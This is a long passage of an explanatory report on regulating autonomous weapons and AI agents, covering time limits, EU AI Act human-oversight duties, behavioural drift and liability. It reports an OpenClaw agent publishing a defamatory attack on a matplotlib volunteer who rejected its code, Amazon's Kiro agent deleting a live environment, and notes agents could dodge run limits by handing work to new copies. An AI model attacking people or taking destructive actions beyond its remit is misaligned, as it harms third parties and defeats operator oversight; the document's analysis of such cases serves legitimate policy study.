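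Precision alone would not have saved the people at the depot, because the weapon hit its intended target. A weapon that could recognise a crowd and abort might have saved them, but a fixed time limit could prohibit that weapon while allowing a cruder one with a shorter flight. This is a serious argument against a single time limit for all weapons, but it depends on evidence that the weapon recognises civilians reliably in smoke, in darkness and when an enemy is trying to deceive it. Militaries rarely publish such evidence.

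Supporters of a treaty reply that states already disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* cites this disagreement as a reason for new rules to clarify how the law applies. The UN human rights office also warns that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals. A treaty wouldn't bind criminal gangs directly, but it could reduce the number of manufacturers and legal buyers from which they might get such weapons.

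The two sides agree more on practical limits than on whether those limits should be legally binding. The United States applies time and area limits to its own weapons, and the expert group agreed to such measures by consensus. But under existing law, a tribunal has to decide whether a commander's judgement was reasonable, usually after the strike and with incomplete evidence. If a treaty set a maximum duration, the tribunal could establish a breach by comparing the weapon's activation time with the time of the strike, if it could obtain both.

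### Checking a limit in software

A programmer can write a time or area limit in a few lines of code. The weapon compares its clock with a deadline and its position with a boundary, then stops searching if it has passed either. The clock and navigation system must be reliable, because a weapon that receives false satellite signals may calculate that it is inside its programmed area while it is flying over a town outside it. Developers of commercial software have proposed authority that expires in a similar way.

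Outsiders can rarely inspect the code that sets these limits. An inspector can count missile launchers, but two drones that look identical may have time limits of ten minutes and ten hours, and their owner can change either limit with a software update after the inspection. Governments also keep the code secret because an enemy who knew a weapon's limits could wait until its time ran out or stay just outside its permitted area.

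The Pentagon does not disclose which weapons go through its own review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In 2026, a congressional watchdog got a rare look at military AI by surveying officials on ten projects, including targeting and surveillance tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but the answers suggest that some of the records an inspector would need may never exist.

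Physical limits are easier to check than software limits. A drone with fuel for 40 minutes can't circle for six hours, whatever its software permits, and engineers can estimate its endurance from a captured drone or a wreck. A regulator could therefore limit fuel or battery capacity as well as programmed time. This would not work for a weapon that can land, save power and wait for a target, so it would also need a mechanism that disables it, like the backup in a scattered mine.

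Sealed logs could help investigate a suspected violation if they recorded the activation time, the programmed limits, the operator's commands and the location of each strike. The weapon would have to transmit them before it exploded, which jamming may prevent, and its owner would have to release them. The Cruise case showed that an operator can leave the most important seconds out of its first reports, and a government at war has stronger reasons to withhold such details.

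A treaty can be useful even when compliance is hard to verify. The same Convention's ban on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, but it still makes clear to soldiers, manufacturers and courts what is illegal. However, a state could break a time limit with a software update, without building a new weapon, so other governments would have little warning before the weapon was used.

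## The EU AI Act: human oversight applied to agents

The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons. It requires effective human oversight of the civilian systems it classes as high-risk. But it sets no figure for that oversight, like the ten seconds a driver gets to take over or the message rates in trading law, so the companies that make and use an agent have to work out how often a person should check it.

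### How the Act reaches agents without naming them

The Act regulates "AI systems" and doesn't define AI agents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the amended text of Article 3(1), which defines AI systems as machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. An agent that plans its own steps and sends emails fits this definition, and so does a program that only suggests films. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that agents are not a separate category and that the existing rules apply to them.

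Most of the Act's obligations depend on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. It is normally also high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A *provider* develops a system and supplies it under its own name, while a *deployer* is an organisation that uses one.

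Autonomy alone therefore doesn't make a system high-risk. An agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers for a month without supervision normally wouldn't be high-risk. A machine-learning program that ranks job applicants once a week is, even if a recruiter checks every result. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents built on the same technology. The one that screens CVs faces the full set of high-risk duties, while the one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

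The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make high-risk classification hard to avoid. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, adding a human reviewer would not change a system's classification under the draft, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose would count as one system, so a supplier couldn't avoid classification by having one agent rank applicants and another send the rejection emails. According to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a contract term forbidding high-risk use wouldn't prevent classification either if the supplier's other materials point to such use.

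The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). It does not appear to have done so by early December.

Autonomy matters more directly for the general-purpose models on which most agents run. The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. According to the Commission, a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive in that designation under Annex XIII. The provider must then test the model against attack, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering. Designation doesn't make every agent built on the model high-risk.

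Classifying a system by its purpose works less well when an agent can take on new uses without being directed to. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, considers a general-purpose assistant that gains planning and external tools after a company has connected it to its internal systems. The assistant might then start contributing to a high-risk task it was not deployed for, such as hiring. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. Schnurr argues that this rule fits badly when the purpose emerges from the system's own behaviour and nobody has decided to change it.

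### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III purposes such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed and do not depend on when technical standards are completed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

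The duties generally apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before they began only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore start using a recruitment agent in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for years. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early. It also leaves room for dispute about whether adding a tool to an agent, or the growth of its memory, counts as a significant design change.

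Some rules already apply to agents of every risk level. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and since August 2026 it has required providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The provider can build safeguards into the system, such as a limit on outgoing emails, or specify measures for the deployer, such as having trained staff on call. The people responsible must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

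- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use an output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

To halt safely, the system would need to finish or undo its current action, pause all other work and give staff a list of what it has done. If staff just cut an agent's power after it has marked an applicant as rejected but before it has told her, the employer's records will show a rejection she hasn't heard about.

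The stop function also depends on someone using it. UN Regulation 157 specifies what an automated car must do when its driver fails to respond, but Article 14 contains no such general fallback. A provider could add one voluntarily or because its risk assessment shows a need for it. For instance, the agent could pause if nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes.

Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera feed to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

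High-risk systems must also record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk.

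If a deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In the 2024 text of Article 73, a provider has at most 15 days to report to the national authority, 10 if someone has died, and two if critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption. These limits run from when a company becomes aware of the incident, so if an agent causes a serious incident on Friday night and nobody reads the log until Monday, the period starts on Monday.

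### A recruitment agent that works overnight

Suppose a private employer uses a vendor's agent to screen applications for warehouse jobs. The agent starts at 8 p.m. and has emailed 2,000 rejections, nearly three a minute, by the time a recruiter logs on at 8 a.m.

The agent is high-risk because its purpose is recruitment. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but this one makes the decision. From December 2027 the vendor must manage the system's risks, check its data, document it and design it for human oversight. The vendor then certifies its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside assessor for recruitment systems. The employer must provide trained overseers and tell applicants that it is using the system. If the employer had built the tool itself from a general-purpose chatbot, it would have the provider's duties as well.

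The table shows what oversight might involve.

| Stage | Possible oversight | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | A recruiter approves the criteria; the vendor tests the agent on past applications; the agent may draft rejections but not send them | The number of test cases and the acceptable error rate |
| During the run | Software pauses the agent after a set number of rejections, or if the rejection rate leaves its normal range, and alerts someone on call | Whether anyone must be on call, how fast they must respond and how many decisions may pass |
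| After the run | A recruiter reviews borderline cases and a random sample, then releases the emails | The size of the sample and how soon the review must happen |

Holding the emails until morning is probably the most valuable of these measures. The agent can still read applications all night, and whenever someone stops it, no applicant will have been wrongly informed. The drawback is that applicants wait a few hours longer.

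It is less clear that the Act requires this. Nannini and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring human approval before each decision only for biometric identification. For other systems, the type of oversight depends on the provider's assessment of the remaining risk, and reviewing decisions afterwards is not enough if irreversible actions make that risk unacceptable. The vendor could argue that a rejection is reversible while the job is still open. An applicant could reply that applicants rarely learn that they were rejected by mistake, and may have taken another job by the time anyone notices.

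The wording on timing is ambiguous. People must be able to oversee AI systems "during the period in which they are in use", which could mean that someone has to be available all night or only that the system has a working stop button. A lawyer could defend an intervention interval of five minutes or 12 hours. Brokers in the United States also choose their own trading limits, but the law requires their systems to block any order that exceeds them. Article 14 doesn't specify any event that must stop the agent.

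Data protection law may help applicants sooner. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but the applicant can then usually demand human review. This right already applies, although applicants have to know about it and use it after they are rejected.

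Spending 30 seconds on each of the 2,000 rejections would take almost 17 hours, so the recruiter will probably check a sample. If 100 of the rejections are wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 20 are wrong, the chance falls to about 40%, and the recruiter would need to check about 280 to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the recruiter recognises every mistake in the sample.

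### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Research gives little support for that assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight these policies require. He warned that an ineffective overseer can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shift blame away from those who chose it. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

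*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow recommendations from a discriminatory system as from one designed to be fair.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured the same group up to 90% of the time. They had no real vacancy to fill and wouldn't have to work with the people they chose, so recruiters might be more careful. But recruiters have less time for each application when the agent sends them 2,000.

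Training may not solve the problem. In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had received 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and their average diagnostic score was 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw sound advice. The trial was small and had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped, but it does show that bad advice can still mislead doctors with AI training.

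Anthropic's 2026 test of coding approvals had a similar result with actions instead of advice. Fewer than 14% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. None of these experiments tested a recruiter reviewing an agent's work the next morning, so they don't give an error rate for the example. If the recruiter recognised only half of the wrongful rejections, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 280 would drop from 95% to about 77%.

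Article 14 deals with automation bias mainly by requiring providers to help overseers stay aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A recruiter who must clear 300 cases before lunch will probably accept most of the agent's decisions, however well she understands the risk. The vendor controls the design of her screen but not her workload, which her employer sets.

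An employer could measure the problem directly by adding known mistakes to the recruiter's sample. If it planted 20 clearly qualified applicants among the rejections and the recruiter flagged 14, it would estimate that the review catches about 70% of such mistakes. It could then change the screen, for example by showing the application before the agent's verdict, and repeat the test. A regulator could ask for these results as evidence that oversight is "effective", since they would be more informative than a training certificate.

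### Substantial modification and behavioural drift

A provider assesses a high-risk system before selling it, but an agent can behave differently a few months later. Under the Act, a system that undergoes a *substantial modification* counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Anyone other than the provider who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

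Schnurr illustrates the boundary of substantial modification with a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer feeds the tool staff performance data, uses it for internal promotions and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. This is less certain if the retailer extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the last 12 months of applications or lowers the cut-off score through the vendor's own settings. The vendor could also replace the underlying language model, which might change the results more than anything the retailer does.

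For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the original one. The FDA's approved plans for insulin pumps work similarly. Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the original assessment, because a broader definition means fewer changes need a new assessment. The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and could require the planned changes to be specific, as the FDA does.

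Agents can also start to behave differently without any update to their model or code. Suppose a hiring manager turns down several candidates who live far from the warehouse, and the recruitment agent uses its memory, a feature the vendor advertised, to save a note that long commutes are a problem. Weeks later, it is rejecting applicants from certain postcodes for every job, and most residents of those areas belong to an ethnic minority.

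For Nannini and colleagues, the answer would depend on what the vendor had assessed. In their view, an agent can choose among documented tools or use information from the current session without becoming a new system, if the provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. Learning that changes the model after sale may be a substantial modification if the assessment didn't cover it. The hardest case is emergent drift, when an agent finds unexpected ways to combine its tools or its memory gradually changes how it works. The postcode rule is an example of such drift, unless the vendor had tested how the memory could affect different groups of applicants.

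Even a diligent vendor might not notice the change. If the agent processes 2,500 applications a night and normally rejects 80% of them, chance would usually move the nightly rate by no more than about two percentage points, so a rise to 85% would stand out. But if only 40 of those applicants come from the affected postcodes, chance can move their rejection rate by about 13 points either way. A rise from 80% to 90% in that group could pass as normal variation for weeks unless the vendor combined the results of many nights.

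Nannini and colleagues propose that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with the assessed baseline, and reassess the agent when the difference exceeds a set threshold. With snapshots, an investigator could find the note about commuting and rerun old applications with and without it. But the vendor would have to store a lot of personal data, which data protection law restricts.

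An agent may also behave differently because another system has changed. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI tool estimates patients' risk before surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An approved update to the first tool improves its accuracy for elderly patients but changes the meaning of its scores, so the second may miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has altered the second tool, and perhaps neither tool has undergone a substantial modification. A recruitment agent that relies on another company's skills test could fail in the same way, and snapshots of the agent alone wouldn't show why.

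### Whether the law or the agents have to change

Nannini and colleagues conclude that existing law covers agents and that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't meet the law's requirements. If a provider can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did when it was assessed, it can't show that the agent is accurate, robust and under effective oversight. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that these requirements were already binding, but the July amendment postponed them, so their argument will apply to providers of recruitment agents from December 2027.

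Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. They object that its accuracy requirement assumes a correct answer, which may not exist when an agent allocates housing assistance and must balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. They also argue that Article 14 treats stopping a system as simple, although an agent can place orders or complete transactions that nobody can undo. In their view, useful oversight requires automated logging and anomaly detection as well as human attention.

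The two papers agree on much of the remedy. Nannini and colleagues also want controls outside the model, because an agent may ignore instructions in its prompt, and they suggest removing dangerous functions from the tools it can reach. The papers differ mainly on who has to solve the problem. If Nannini and colleagues are right, a provider that can't trace its agent's behaviour must change the agent or keep it off the market. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the EU to first say what compliance means for an agent.

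The recruitment example partly supports each objection. The objection to the stop button is weak here because the vendor can create a safe state by holding the rejections in a queue. The objection about accuracy is much stronger. Experienced recruiters may disagree about who deserves an interview, so neither the vendor nor an inspector has a complete set of correct answers for the 2,000 decisions. They can still test for clear mistakes and for different treatment of similar applicants.

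Both arguments about Article 14 also fail to cover most agents, because most are not high-risk. Gardhouse and Oueslati begin by reporting that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour outage. Nannini and colleagues classify coding agents as normally subject to transparency rules and perhaps separate cybersecurity law. Better guidance on Article 14 would therefore probably not have applied to Kiro, unless Kiro was a safety component of critical infrastructure. To cover such agents, lawmakers would have to add a purpose to Annex III or regulate some actions, such as deleting a live database, regardless of the agent's purpose.

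The European Commission has taken neither side. It considers the Act's definitions sufficient to cover agents, but describes its regulatory thinking as "only preliminary" and says it will consider further strategies if necessary. It has also invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security.

More detailed rules on oversight are supposed to come from a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only the standard on quality management, and the one that covers human oversight was still in development. A separate international draft on oversight won't supply these rules, because it offers only guidance and, according to Nannini and colleagues,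 assumes a system that presents individual outputs to a human reviewer.

Even a finished standard might only require providers to choose an interval and document their reasons. A more useful one would make them state the maximum number of unreviewed decisions, what the agent does when nobody answers an alert, and how many planted mistakes its reviewers caught. If the standard isn't ready by 2 December 2027, the duties will apply anyway, and the recruitment vendor will have to justify the 12-hour interval using only the wording of Article 14.

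## Always-on software agents: who answers for unreviewed acts

The hypothetical recruitment agent stops at 8 a.m., when a recruiter reviews its work. A personal agent may have no scheduled review, and it can run for weeks on a home computer or a rented server whether or not its user reads its output. It may harm a stranger, and a court then has to decide who is responsible for an act that nobody reviewed.

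### How OpenClaw keeps going

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that turns a language model into a personal agent. According to *OpenClaw*, an online guide, the software launched in late January 2026, runs on the user's device, connects to messaging apps and keeps its memory in plain text files. A program called the Gateway runs continuously and calls the language model only when there is something to do.

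A scheduler in the Gateway decides when the agent wakes. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs* (2026) explains that the scheduler saves its jobs to disk, so they survive a restart. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes a separate periodic turn in which the agent raises anything that needs attention. The default interval is 30 minutes, or 48 wake-ups a day, according to Remote OpenClaw, a vendor's blog. The same blog says that an agent woken by the scheduler has all the tools it would have when responding to a user's typed request.

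The model starts each session with no record of the last, so the agent reads memory files to find out what it was doing. One file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality and rules, and the standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. An optional OpenClaw feature, described in the *Quick decision guide*, infers follow-up tasks from ordinary conversation, so an agent may return to a subject that its user only mentioned.

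The agent also needs standing credentials, meaning passwords and access keys that stay valid while the user is away. The law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) points out that an agent needs access to accounts, and sometimes to payment details, to do anything useful.

### Where one run ends

Suppose a law limited each unsupervised run to one hour and counted each waking as a new run. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes, works for two minutes and stops would work 96 minutes a day without ever reaching the limit, and it could continue for a year. The table shows why other definitions of a run also cause problems.

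| A run lasts | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| From a wake-up until the model stops | The agent in the example never exceeds two minutes |
| As long as a task is open in the software's log | OpenClaw's regular wake-ups create no task record |
| From starting the Gateway to shutting it down | A restart resets the clock, but the saved jobs resume |
| From one human intervention to the next | Someone has to decide which messages count as interventions |

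The last definition fits the risk best because it measures how long the agent has gone without a check, even if the program stops in between. But a user who only asks "any news?" hasn't checked anything. A workable rule would reset the clock only when the user has seen a list of the agent's recent actions and has either approved them or changed something. It would also have to count the actions of every session and helper program together, or an agent could avoid the limit by passing its work to a new copy.

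### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had sent the project so many poor contributions that it began to require a human who could show that they understood each change, according to the post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026).

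In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun proposed code for a small speed improvement. Shambaugh recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the code. Willison (2026) recorded at the time, in *12th February 2026*, that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and attacked him by name.

Shambaugh investigated the case in a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. In the instalment on forensics, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours in and posted an apology during the remaining 51 hours.

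The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and a further instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog, and set and manage its own reminders for almost everything. When the agent reported comments on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and let the agent run for six days afterwards.

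Those brief replies kept the operator in touch with the agent, but they were not human interventions, because the operator had not read the post and so had no basis for stopping it. The operator sent a message saying the agent should act more professionally only after the attack was public and had drawn criticism.

Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Nobody can verify an anonymous statement, and the 59 hours of activity show that software was working through the night but not who suggested the post. If the operator ordered the attack, the operator is clearly responsible for it, like anyone who has someone else write one.

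In SOUL.md, the agent had plain-English instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and to champion free speech. Nobody had used the elaborate tricks normally needed to get a model to misbehave. The operator could not say when two of those lines had appeared, and either the operator or the agent could have written them. A dated record of changes to the file would have answered the question.

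The operator had also put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. That protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent still had permission to publish. A limit on the number of actions would not have helped him, since a single post did most of the damage. If the agent had needed approval for any post about a named person, the operator would have had a chance to stop the post.

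### Amazon's Kiro outage

Permissions were also central to the December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

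Amazon calls the report inaccurate and blames user error. It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It attributes the event to a misconfigured role (a set of access rights) and argues that the same mistake could have caused trouble with any tool or with a manual change. Amazon also denies a second AWS outage that the newspaper had reported, but does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment.

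The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the agent chose a method that involved deletion and excessive permissions allowed it to proceed. In a forum copy of the newspaper's text, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, Amazon adds that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed anyone else's approval.

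Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an obvious interest in blaming the settings. But its remedy included mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems, so it evidently thought a second person's check was worth adding. Amazon had built the agent, deployed it and run the system it damaged, so nobody had to argue about who should pay. If another company had used Kiro with the same settings, that company and Amazon would probably have disagreed about whether the permissions or the agent caused the loss.

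### Contracts that nobody reviewed

An agent with a payment card can also commit its user to a purchase. In the United States, section 14 of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the Act. Its definition of an electronic agent covers any program that someone uses to act without an individual's review, which includes both OpenClaw and a simple ordering system. The official comments treat the program as a tool, and the person who uses it is generally bound by the result.

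The Act protects individuals from some of their errors. A shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on an automated website can cancel the order if the site gave no chance to correct the number, as long as the shopper acts promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods. This protection doesn't cover someone whose own agent orders 10 instead of 1, because the individual made no error in dealing with the seller's machine. That person has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

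The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, deals with such surprises directly. It is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. Like the US Act, it recognises contracts that no person reviewed, and unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party may not rely on an action if two conditions are both met:

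- the user could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Suppose a woman who works from home asks her agent to keep her stocked with printer paper, and it orders 500 boxes overnight. She could probably escape the contract under the Model Law, because she could not reasonably have expected the order and a seller that looked at the delivery address would realise that. If the agent ordered six boxes instead of one, the seller would have no reason to suspect anything, and she would have to pay.

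A persistent agent creates a harder case when it repeats an error. If it fails to save a note that it has already bought paper, it might order a $40 box at each of its 48 daily wake-ups, spending $1,920 a day. A single seller should notice after a few orders, but if the agent spreads them over 20 shops, each shop sees two or three ordinary purchases and can enforce them all. Because the second condition protects honest sellers, the user bears the loss whenever the error is visible only in the total. A daily limit on the card would stop the agent after the first few boxes.

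### Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts

The best-known judgment on automated mistakes is *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that needed no human input. In April 2017 a fault cut off Quoine's own trading program from outside prices. The program stopped placing orders, which left very few orders in the exchange's market for trading ether against bitcoin.

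The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that some customers who traded with borrowed money had too little collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price on offer. The only substantial offers came from B2C2, whose program defaulted to a price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it lacked market data. Customers therefore paid about 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether.

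Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void for *unilateral mistake*, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side is wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. But both sides had traded through software, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened.

The majority therefore asked whether B2C2's programmer had written the program knowing that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to profit from that. Anything he learned after writing the code but before the trades could also count. They found that he had not known or intended this, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades, and he thought the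 mistake was obvious.

The majority's test works because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same output. The programmer's intentions can therefore explain each price it offered. With OpenClaw, the developer never considers the price, the user only sets a goal, and the language model may write a different offer each time. The majority did not have to decide whose knowledge would count for an agent like this.

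If courts looked only at what the user knew when setting up the agent, a user could profit from other people's errors by never reading the log. Mance's approach would remove that advantage, but traders would have to wait longer to be sure that an unusual bargain was final. The Model Law does not fully resolve the problem, because its test is what the other party "could reasonably be expected to have known", and a court would still have to decide whether it expects someone to be watching overnight.

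### Harm to people outside the contract

Shambaugh had no contract with the agent's operator, so his claim would depend on tort, the law of civil wrongs. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), the law lecturer Jordi Weinstock compares agents to Pomeranians and wolves. The victim of a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but the victim of a wolf has nobody to sue. MJ Rathbun was more like the Pomeranian because someone was responsible for it, but its operator was anonymous and Shambaugh couldn't find out whom to sue.

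English law starts from a similar point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of legal experts, thinks AI has no legal personality, so liability must fall on people or companies, according to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Consults On Draft Legal Statement*. In its final statement, summarised in Mondaq's *AI Liability*, the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes and negligence to provide the main framework for the rest. The taskforce predicts how judges will decide but can't bind them.

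To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below a reasonable standard, and that this caused a kind of harm the law compensates. Damage to reputation usually falls under defamation instead, but US law requires at least negligence there too before a private person can win damages. The operator in the matplotlib case could argue that nobody had foreseen such an attack, since Shambaugh himself calls it the first of its kind. That argument is much weaker for the six days after publication, and later operators can hardly use it.

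Shambaugh would find it difficult to prove causation against anyone further up the supply chain. The operator had switched among models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh would have to show which model wrote the post and what its developer should have done differently. The taskforce suggests that a developer might take on a duty of care by continuing to supply software updates, or might be liable for creating a "source of danger".

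A defendant may also argue that the agent acted on its own. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a reply by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who point out that courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. In their view, a court can attribute an agent's conduct to its developer or user without treating the agent as a person. The factors they would consider include how far the agent departed from its instructions and whether it pursued a goal despite obstacles. Courts have not adopted this test.

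The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI and cloud services, as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A court can presume the defect if the company refuses to disclose evidence, which should help claimants who cannot access an agent's logs.

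The Directive would have done little for the victims of either incident, even if it had been in force. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not for an attack on their reputation. Companies that lost access to an AWS service couldn't claim, because only individuals can. The Directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a paid product can still be liable, so the exemption might cover an agent given away for free but not a commercial version of it.

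In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed similar changes. Under one proposal, when a defect is exceptionally hard to prove, the company could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or try to disprove it and risk paying in full, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* (2026). The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, so this is not yet law.

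### Moving responsibility towards developers

Lisa Soder, Julia Smakman and their co-authors draw on the law of self-driving vehicles to propose a sliding scale, on which responsibility would shift towards the developer as users lose control over an agent's individual actions. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, a user who approves each step would carry most of the responsibility, and a user who only observes would carry little. The argument for this shift is that developers understand an unsupervised agent better than its users do and can improve every copy at once.

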